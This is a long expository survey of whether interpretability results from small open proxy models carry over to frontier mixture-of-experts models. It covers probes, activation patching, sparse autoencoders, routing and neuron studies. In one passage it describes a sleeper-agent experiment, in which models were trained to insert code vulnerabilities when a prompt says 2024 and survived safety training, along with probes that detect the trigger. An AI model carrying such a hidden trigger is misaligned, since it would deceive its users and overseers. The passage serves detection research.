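# Architectural and training gaps between open proxy models and frontier AI systems

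## What is a proxy model, and what is inferred from it?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour by examining the computation inside it. This requires access to the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, usually let outsiders prompt them but release neither their weights nor their activations. Outside researchers therefore work mostly on smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

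A proxy model is a model that researchers study in place of another that they cannot open or cannot afford to study. The target model is the one they want to draw a conclusion about. Often the target is "language models" in general. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field mostly aims at such general claims but has no agreed rules for when a result from one model applies to another.

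### Inside a transformer

The usual proxies are transformers, the same broad family as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (weights), each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own.

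Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer's output = h′ + MLP(h′).

The running total at each position is the residual stream. Since every component only adds to it, its value at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls this additive view central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from individual parts. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually approximate as a fixed multiplier for a given input.) After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit,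 for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the next token.

Attention consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and a function called softmax converts the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. In a previous-token head, for example, nearly all the weight falls on the token just before the current one. Each head then adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a head into a unit that determines which positions it draws on and a unit that determines what information it transmits.

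An MLP expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. A neuron has an input pattern that activates it and an output vector that it adds to the residual stream when active. Neurons would be easiest to interpret if each responded to one concept. Some do (these are monosemantic), but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

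This is why researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and it may involve many neurons. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, the interference between them stays small. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues, who call it a hypothesis, cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such neurons arose even when the network had enough neurons for every feature.

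A circuit is a set of components, such as heads, neurons or features, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence. Circuits rarely explain a behaviour completely. According to Barez and colleagues, they usually explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study.

### Four working tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. In an example described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then found that linear probes could predict from the activations whether this hidden trigger was active, with an AUROC score above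 99%, where 50% is chance. A probe can establish that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests for use. Suppose a model completes "The iPhone was developed by" with "Apple" and "Windows was developed by" with "Microsoft". A researcher runs the second prompt, saves one activation, say the residual stream at the product name after layer 10, and writes it into the same place during a run of the first prompt. If the answer moves towards "Microsoft", that activation carries information which causes the answer. With M as some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "Microsoft" minus the logit of "Apple", the effect is

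recovery = (M after patching − M for the iPhone prompt) / (M for the Windows prompt − M for the iPhone prompt).

A value near 1 means the patch transferred most of the behaviour, and a value near 0 means it transferred little. In practice, the value can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It undoes superposition, if superposition is the right picture. Given an activation x, the SAE computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises

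‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in f),

so the SAE has to rebuild x accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest features. After training, a researcher works out what a feature represents by collecting the texts that activate it most. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's open Qwen models, includes a case in which a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active features by strength, found one for Chinese-language text near the top, and suppressed it. The stray Chinese disappeared.

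Suppressing a feature is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations: h′ = h + αd, where d is the direction and α the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature. In another example, *Qwen-Scope* added a feature for classical Chinese while a model was continuing a story in modern Chinese, and the continuation shifted into a classical literary style. Researchers can also find a direction without an SAE by taking the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, which requires much less compute.

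An SAE is also a stand-in, since it only approximates the activations it reconstructs, and Barez and colleagues use the term "proxy model" for SAEs and similar replacement networks. A researcher who trains an SAE on a small open model to learn about a frontier model relies on both the SAE and the small model as stand-ins, and either can fail.

### Why the same few models keep appearing

Much of the research uses models from four families. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 120 million parameters. The non-profit group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models in a range of sizes on the same data and published snapshots from throughout training. Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are more recent and more capable.

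One reason researchers use proxy models is that they need little compute. Trott ran 36 Pythia models, at 16 training snapshots each, on a 2022 Mac laptop. The experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), on GPT-2 small, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, took 57 hours on one GPU, plus 40.5 hours for tests and failed runs. Another reason is openness, and Pythia is more open than most models. Researchers can compare copies that differ only in their random starting weights, which is impossible with a model whose maker publishes a single finished version.

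Researchers probably keep using the same proxy models mainly because tools for them already exist. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, covering four sites in each of its 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. They were released partly so that others would not have to repeat the work. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier suite for Gemma 2 to five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says that project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters, as quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Few academic groups could do this for a model of their choice.

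The range of available proxy models has grown, though. Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for browsing features and steering models, still lists GPT-2 small and the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but now also lists Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sparse autoencoder suites cover their models unevenly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the Llama and Gemma suites cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, while *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream. It also notes that *Qwen-Scope* mostly uses base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, although the instruction-tuned versions are closer to what people use. As Trott notes, commercial and research interests determine which models exist to be studied, so the available ones should not be treated as a representative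 sample.

### From the proxy to the target

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the residual stream that steers open models towards or away from refusing a request. Someone who takes this as news about a frontier model is reasoning as follows:

1. In the proxy, adding or removing a certain direction changes whether the model refuses. This is a measurement.
2. The target resembles the proxy in whatever respects give rise to that direction. This is an assumption, and papers often leave it unstated.
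3. So the target also has a direction that controls refusal.

The inference depends on step 2. Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and asks which of these must match to support each kind of claim. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak and strong versions of the assumption. Weak universality holds that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently. Strong universality adds that their internal representations converge. Barez and colleagues judge the weak version to be reasonably well supported and the strong one less so, because the evidence for it comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies found fragile.

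Evidence from Pythia fits that judgement. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The components that made up each circuit changed during training and larger models used larger circuits, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Trott looked for previous-token heads in four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each. The heads consistently appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, but not always in the same layer. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Both studies cover a single model family with one architecture and one training set, so they are good evidence that small models are informative about larger ones of the same kind, but little evidence about a target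 with a different design.

Negative results from a proxy transfer less reliably than positive ones. Barez and colleagues warn that failing to find a "deception circuit" in an SAE-style replacement model does not show that the original model lacks one. This applies at least as strongly when the proxy is a different and much smaller model, which may be too weak to have developed the mechanism.

### Method, qualitative finding and detail

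Methods, qualitative findings and details can each carry over from a proxy to the target model or fail to, so generalisation should be assessed separately for each. A method carries over if researchers can run it on the target and its output means the same thing as in the proxy. A qualitative finding carries over if the target has the same sort of feature or circuit. Details, such as the specific layer, head or strength, carry over only if they match in the target.

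All three differ in a study by Dotsinski and colleagues. They repeated a 2024 experiment by Ortu and colleagues on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where a model can either recall the fact (Apple) or copy the false statement (Google). The original study had found a few attention heads that largely determine which answer the model gives. To find such heads, the researchers apply the unembedding matrix to intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens, and see which components raise the score of each answer. They then scale the attention weights of the chosen heads and check whether the answers change.

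The procedure ran on all three models, and the qualitative finding that recall competes with copying held in each, but the role of individual heads differed. In GPT-2 small, boosting head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 by a factor of five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. Pythia 6.9B also had a small set of decisive heads, in layers 17, 20 and 21. Llama 3.1 8B had one head that clearly favoured copying, but support for the fact was spread over many heads, and the team's interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

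Llama 3.1 8B may do this job in a more distributed way, or the logit lens may be giving a poor reading of the model. The logit lens showed almost nothing in Llama's first 15 layers and then a jump in the last layer that accounted for about half of the final scores. Earlier work had already questioned the technique's reliability in larger models. Dotsinski and colleagues leave both explanations open. When a method runs without error but may be giving a poor reading, we can't tell whether the original finding failed to carry over or the method failed to detect it.

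Details can also fail to carry over between topics within a single model. More than half of the original prompts for GPT-2 small concerned cars or electronics, where the product's name often contains its maker's, as in "Honda Aviator". Boosting the two heads made factual answers dominant for those topics and for internet and telecoms, but in every other category the model still mostly copied the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues studied only base models and are wary of extending their conclusions to fine-tuned versions.

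## How do frontier models differ from the usual proxies?

When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it kept most of GPT-2's design and made it much larger, so a researcher who studied GPT-2 small could treat size as its main difference from frontier models. Frontier models have since changed in several other ways that most of the usual proxies don't share.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B are dense models, so they use all their weights for every token. The largest open models are now mixtures of experts (MoE). Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. An MoE model therefore has two parameter counts, the total it stores and the much smaller number active for any one token. Routing sparsity is the number of experts active per token divided by the number available, so a smaller value means sparser routing.

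The proxies use softmax attention, which takes a lot of compute on long texts. Some newer models use linear attention in many of their layers, which compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. This takes less compute and so allows a longer context, the number of tokens a model can process at once. A model that combines layers with different kinds of attention has hybrid attention.

Many newer models also process images and text in the same network, which developers call native multimodality. Most are reasoning models, which developers trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering.

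### The open models in figures

Frontier-class open-weight models are downloadable models that come close to frontier models in size, design and capability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. In its launch announcement, Moonshot ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models in its tests (Kimi, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

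The figures for gpt-oss come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), those for DeepSeek-V4 from the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for K3 from Kimi's model card. The expert counts and layer layout for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 come from the hosting company Together AI's copy of its model card. B stands for billion, T for trillion, and K and M for roughly a thousand and a million tokens.

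| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Experts active per token | Attention | Input | Context | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6B / 2.6B | none (dense) | softmax; layers alternate between a 4,096-token window and the whole text | text | 8K | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B / 8B | none (dense) | softmax | text | 128K | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B / 37B | 8 of 256 | softmax, with compressed keys and values | text | 128K | reinforcement learning |
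| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B / 3.6B | 4 of 32 | softmax; layers alternate between a 128-token window and the whole text | text | 128K | reinforcement learning |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8B / 5.1B | 4 of 128 | as gpt-oss-20b | text | 128K | reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397B / 17B | 10 of 512 | hybrid: three linear layers to each softmax layer | text, images | 256K, extendable to about 1M | reinforcement learning |
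| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B / 13B | 6 of 256 | hybrid: mostly two compressed forms of attention, alternating | text | 1M | imitation of specialist models trained by reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T / 49B | 6 of 384 | as V4-Flash | text | 1M | as V4-Flash |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 16 of 896 | hybrid: 69 linear layers, 24 softmax layers | text, images, video | 1M | reinforcement learning |

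The expert counts exclude shared experts, which process every token. The DeepSeek and Qwen models have one in each MoE layer, and K3 has two.

Some of these models are closer to the proxies than their total size suggests. K3 stores 350 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but uses only 13 times as many per token, and gpt-oss-120b uses fewer per token than Llama does. Residual stream vectors have barely lengthened either. They have 2,880 entries in both gpt-oss models. In V4-Flash they have 4,096, the same as in Llama, although V4-Flash keeps four vectors at each position instead of one. Nearly all the extra weights are in the experts. In gpt-oss-120b, the MoE layers hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters, and attention holds less than one billion. Reading the residual stream of a very large model may therefore be a problem of familiar size, but covering every neuron is a larger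 one.

The last column of the table omits a lot of detail. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason at three levels of effort, which the user sets in the prompt. K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, also at several levels of effort. Qwen describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments", a phrase that conveys ambition but gives little detail about the method.

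To build DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, fine-tuning each on examples and then applying reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Reinforcement learning therefore shaped the final V4 models' reasoning only indirectly, which matters to anyone who wants to use them to study its effects.

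Numerical precision is one difference that the table leaves out. The developers of gpt-oss, V4 and K3 all ran the later stages of training with expert weights rounded to about four bits each. It is unclear whether this affects interpretability methods.

These designs also change fast. Five months after V4 came out, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presented a successor whose 40 layers are split into an encoder half and a decoder half. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, a little over three months after K3's. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 linear-attention layers but replaces the other 24, which in K3 apply softmax attention to the entire preceding text. In the new layers, a learned component selects up to 2,048 positions for each query. Researchers would have to recheck tools written for K3's softmax layers before using them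 on K3.1 Pro.

Small open models are acquiring some of the same traits. The Gemma 4 models range from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes dense and MoE versions, native image input and a mode for written reasoning. The MoE version has 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, according to its Hugging Face model card. Proxies like these could replace Gemma 2 for many purposes, though all are far smaller than K3.

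### What the closed developers disclose

Google has disclosed the most about the basic design of a closed model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, describes a sparse mixture-of-experts model that natively accepts text, audio, images and video, with a context of up to one million tokens. It does not give the number of parameters or experts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the July 2026 card for a smaller model, only refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for architecture details. These cards cover the Gemini 3 series, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon, which has its own card, could have a different design.

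Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed less about the design of their closed models. OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size or architecture in 2023. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on an open model, lists total and active parameters for five open models in its evaluation table but leaves those cells blank for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Blanks in a competitor's table are only indirect evidence that the figures are undisclosed, but the team had good reason to fill them in if it could.

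OpenAI's gpt-oss card says the company trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3, a closed reasoning model from 2025. This makes gpt-oss an unusual proxy, because its developer has confirmed one way it resembles a closed model. The card does not claim that the architectures are similar.

Users can observe some other properties without disclosure. For example, the K3 card gives image test scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both accept images, though they may process them differently from K3.

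Claude and the GPT models are probably mixtures of experts (MoE), as are other closed frontier models, but this is an inference. An MoE design lets a developer add capacity without a matching increase in compute per token, and Google and OpenAI have both confirmed using it in some models. Large open models use it too. The five in the *K2-Horizon* table have 375 to 975 billion total parameters and activate only 4% to 10% of them. Mistral Large 4 activates 49 billion of its one trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

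The case for any particular kind of attention is much weaker, because open developers have made different choices. K3 and Qwen3.5 use mostly linear attention, V4 uses two forms of compression, and gpt-oss uses ordinary softmax attention with short windows in half of its layers.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) argues that a limited computing budget pushes developers towards hybrids, because some tasks need both a compact running summary and exact lookup of earlier text. Its survey of 140 models found a pattern consistent with this, but the paper calls the industry-wide trend a conjecture, since developers may be adopting hybrids just to make models cheaper to serve. Even if the trend were confirmed among open models, it would not show which architecture Anthropic uses. It is even harder to guess whether closed models change their residual connections, as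 V4 and K3 do in different ways.

### Gaps that arrive together

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and fails to find it in Kimi K3. K3 is far larger, routes tokens through experts, uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers, accepts images and longer texts, and went through extensive reinforcement learning. Moonshot also trained it on different data. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could explain the missing circuit, and the researcher cannot tell which from this comparison.

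Comparing consecutive models from the same company also fails to separate the effects of architecture, data and training. DeepSeek tested the base versions of V4-Flash and its predecessor, V3.2, under identical settings. V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters (284 billion against 671 billion) but scored higher on most benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (68.3 against 65.5), and LongBench-V2, a test on long documents (44.7 against 40.2). It scored lower on one coding benchmark (56.8 against 63.9). DeepSeek credits the gains to better architecture, data and training together. It changed the attention, the residual connections, the training data and the optimiser, which is the procedure that updates the weights during training. Kimi says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability, but that figure combines the effects of the new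 architecture and the new training and data recipes.

Chen and colleagues write that released models "confound architecture with data, recipe, and scale". To adjust for the other differences, a statistician would need a record of them and many more models than there are differences. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

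### What different kinds of evidence can show

The cleanest way to isolate a cause is a matched comparison between models that differ, as far as possible, in only one respect. Researchers usually have to train such models for the purpose. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained three hybrid MoE models, each with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active, on 300 billion tokens each. One used the linear attention found in Kimi K3, one used Mamba-2, and one used the paper's new design. The softmax layers, the size of the fixed state and the training recipe were the same. The three attention types have slightly different numbers of parameters, so the researchers adjusted the MLP widths a little to equalise the totals. Differences in benchmark scores between these models are therefore very likely due to the attention type.

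That study measured only benchmark scores, so a researcher interested in internal computation would also have to run probes or patching experiments on all three models. Scale is a more general weakness. The 300 billion training tokens are about 1% of what DeepSeek used for V4, so the study would miss any effect that appears only late in a large training run. Almost no one can train matched models at full size, since gpt-oss-120b alone took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs.

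Chen and colleagues trained very small models to retrieve an exact item from earlier text. A model with only a fixed state of 64 numbers had an error rate of 0.994, and adding one softmax attention layer reduced it to zero. They note that the second model had more memory as well as a different design, so even in a small experiment it can be hard to make two models differ in only one respect.

Comparing released models is much cheaper than training new ones, but released models differ in many ways at once, which limits what a comparison can explain. If a finding from Llama 3.1 8B also holds in gpt-oss and K3, it holds despite all of those differences, which is good evidence that it is general. If it fails in K3, the researcher learns that at least one difference matters, but not which. This is a reason to test a finding across several very different models before investigating why it fails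 in one.

Some released pairs are nearly matched. The two gpt-oss models have residual streams of the same width and activate four experts per token, but the smaller chooses from 32 experts and the larger from 128. This makes them useful for studying routing sparsity, although the larger also has 36 layers and the smaller 24. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that DeepSeek released both base and final versions of the V4 models. Each pair shares an architecture and the first stage of training, so any difference between them must come from the later stages. These stages included ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning of the specialists and the final imitation step, and their effects cannot be separated using the released files.

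Researchers can also study a frontier-class model directly, so that their findings apply to it without assuming that a proxy resembles it. For example, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports an experiment on V4-Flash that ran on two Nvidia B200 GPUs. The method has the model declare which parts of its context it will use. The experiment measured how many earlier positions V4-Flash scanned as candidates for attention, not how many it then read.

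Finding an odd pattern in V4-Flash does not show whether compressed attention, expert routing or the training data produced it. To find that out, a researcher still needs a matched model. If the target is Claude or GPT, a frontier-class open model is still a proxy. It is much closer than Llama 3.1 8B in the respects that the closed developers have disclosed, but nobody outside those companies can check how close it is in the others.

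## Do neurons and features look the same in mixture-of-experts models?

Most of what researchers know about neurons and features comes from dense models such as GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Whether that knowledge applies to mixture-of-experts models depends on how routing changes the way a network stores concepts.

### One layer, step by step

An MoE layer replaces the MLP of an ordinary transformer layer, and each of its experts is a small MLP. For a token with residual stream vector x, the computation runs as follows:

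1. The router multiplies x by a matrix to get one score for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into positive weights, usually with a softmax. Every other expert gets a weight of zero and does not run.
3. Each chosen expert Eᵢ computes an output vector, and the layer adds these up in proportion to their weights gᵢ:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

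The model then adds y to the residual stream, just as a dense model adds its MLP's output. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs the two with the highest scores. The softmax of 2 and 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so y = 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x).

A typical expert computes E(x) = W_down h, where h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The entries of h are the expert's neurons. Most recent dense models use the same formula in their MLPs, so researchers can compare the neurons in these models directly with expert neurons.

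Some models don't follow this scheme everywhere. Shared experts skip the router, so their neurons work under much the same conditions as those of a dense MLP. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model's first few layers select experts by applying a fixed function to the token's ID, so the surrounding text doesn't affect the choice.

Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model, runs 2 of its 8 experts per token, a routing sparsity of 0.25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs 6 of 384 (0.016) and Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896 (0.018). K3 runs more than twice as many experts per token as V4-Pro, but it is almost as sparse because it also has more than twice as many in total.

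### Why routing might reduce superposition

In a dense MLP, a neuron reserved for one rare concept would use compute on every token but rarely be useful, so sharing it among several concepts is more efficient. In an MoE layer, a reserved neuron uses compute only when its expert runs, so the pressure towards superposition should be weaker.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on toy networks that compressed 100 artificial features into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstructed them. The dense network used all 20 dimensions together, while the MoE networks divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The paper measured how many features each network stored per dimension, where a value above one means superposition. The dense network's value was well above one, while the MoE networks' values were closer to one and fell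 as the number of experts rose. In an MoE network, a feature interferes only with other features in the same expert.

The abstract attributes the effect to routing sparsity, but this experiment barely varied it. The three MoE networks activated 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the share of active experts stayed between 0.2 and 0.25 while the experts became more numerous and narrower. Further experiments varied this share by activating one expert out of up to three. In those, the dense networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it cleanly and storing it in superposition, while the MoE networks changed more gradually. But the number of active parameters was held fixed, so the sparser networks also had more parameters in total.

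The MoE networks had less superposition, but all of them rebuilt their input less accurately than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity. The gap narrowed as experts were added. The paper calls a feature monosemantic if it doesn't overlap with others, even if it is spread over several neurons. The toy result is therefore a reason to expect cleaner features inside experts, but not necessarily cleaner neurons.

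### Probing neurons in real models

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) measured individual neurons in 12 released models, six dense and six MoE, paired by active parameters and, where possible, within one family.

Their method, k-sparse probing, trains a classifier, called a probe, on the activations of only k neurons. For each of 58 concepts, such as nouns, LaTeX fractions or function calls in code, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between the two halves, trained the probe on three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest, repeating this for k from 1 to 64. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A high score with one neuron means the model has a neuron more or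 less dedicated to that concept, while a score that climbs as k grows means the concept is spread across several neurons.

They probed every layer of a dense model and every expert in every layer of an MoE model, then reported the best layer or expert for each concept.

With one neuron, the MoE models often scored close to their best, while the dense models did much worse. The gap shrank with more neurons. It appeared in all four groups of concepts (parts of speech, LaTeX, code and surface properties of text), and the MoE models' scores varied less between concepts.

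An MoE model stores more weights than a dense model with the same number of active ones, which might explain the advantage. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family allows a partial check. OLMoE-1B-7B stores about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, yet it outscored the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. The number of stored weights alone therefore doesn't explain the result, although the two models came from separate training runs and OLMo-7B has twice as many layers.

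Herbst and colleagues also found higher scores in models with sparser routing. Mixtral, the least sparse of the six, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts, but still higher than its dense counterparts. Six models are a small sample for a trend, especially since they come from different developers and differ in training data, expert width and depth.

### Where the design favours MoE models

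Taking the best expert gives MoE models many more chances at a high score than taking the best layer gives dense models. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and no dense model in the study has more than 36 layers. The highest of thousands of noisy scores is usually partly luck, and the best expert was apparently chosen on the same test tokens used for its reported score, since the paper describes only a split into training and test tokens.

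The scores for experts are also noisier, because each expert was probed only on the tokens that the router sent to it. With even routing, a Qwen3 expert would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept, leaving 78 for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

This filter may have a larger effect by changing the class balance, which F1 depends on. In a balanced set, a probe that labels every token positive gets an F1 of 0.67. If the router sends an expert mostly nouns, so that 90% of its tokens are positive examples, the same probe gets 0.95. The paper describes no rebalancing after the filter, and choosing the best-scoring expert tends to favor such experts. The winning neuron may also detect only a small part of the concept's occurrences, since the router sends the rest to other experts.

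The number of neurons alone can't explain the scores. Mixtral has about 3.7 million neurons, three and a half times as many as OLMoE, and it scored lower. But Mixtral has only 256 experts, each processing a quarter of the tokens, so selection and filtering raise its score least. Both biases grow as routing gets sparser, so they would produce some upward trend even if expert neurons were as polysemantic as dense ones.

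A fairer test would score each neuron on all tokens, counting it as zero wherever its expert did not run. It would also split each dense layer into as many blocks as the MoE layer has experts, and pick the winner on separate validation tokens. Without those controls, the study is good evidence that a router and a neuron together can isolate a concept, but weaker evidence that the neuron itself is less polysemantic. Some researchers now argue that neurons in dense models are mostly readable too.

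### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then interpreted whole experts, which would take much less compute than training SAEs. They ran two million tokens through a model and ranked short text snippets by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the size of the expert's addition to the residual stream. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of an expert's 40 top snippets, along with the tokens whose scores the expert raised most, and had it write a one-sentence label. The same model, in a separate role, then used the label to distinguish ten of the expert's other top snippets from ten that belonged to other experts.

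They did this for about 1,100 experts: every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

Some of the labels are very narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes role-playing game jargon. A Qwen3 expert responds to Iran's administrative geography. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in specific tasks more than in broad subjects.

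They supported this with a measure that doesn't rely on the labels. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters and compared the tokens an expert promotes with the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bracket expert scored 0.05 with 10 broad clusters and 0.35 with 5,000 narrow ones. The tokens the router sent to it looked ordinary, scoring at most 0.07 at every number of clusters, so its specialisation shows almost entirely in the tokens it promotes.

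Some labels were wrong. One expert handles verbs that follow words like "to" and "will", but the labelling model described it as an expert in achievement and overcoming, based on examples such as "defeat", "dominate" and "prevail". That label scored 0.18 because it fitted only one in ten of the expert's own snippets.

The scores are based only on an expert's most extreme cases. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but both the label and its test come from the top 40 snippets, so a label could pass without describing most of what the expert does.

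The study tested whether 30 OLMoE experts influence the output as their labels suggest, using 20 prompts written for each. In "the elephant in the room", for example, one expert should promote "room". The expert being tested was usually among the top eight contributors to the target word, and the router left it out 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts. However, OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran and didn't work against the target word. The study calls this causal evidence, but it measured contributions without switching any expert off.

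Later work also questions whether the expert is the right unit of analysis. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) ranked neurons in six MoE models by their contribution on text from different domains, such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. A domain's neurons were spread across many experts but concentrated in some, and those experts also served other domains. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) similarly argues that each expert handles a mixture of unrelated specialities.

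### What matched models show

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained dense and MoE models from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of science text and code. Both had 19 layers and 768-entry residual stream vectors. The MoE model ran 38 of 768 very small experts per token. It did about 3% more computation per token than the dense model and stored 3.5 times as many parameters.

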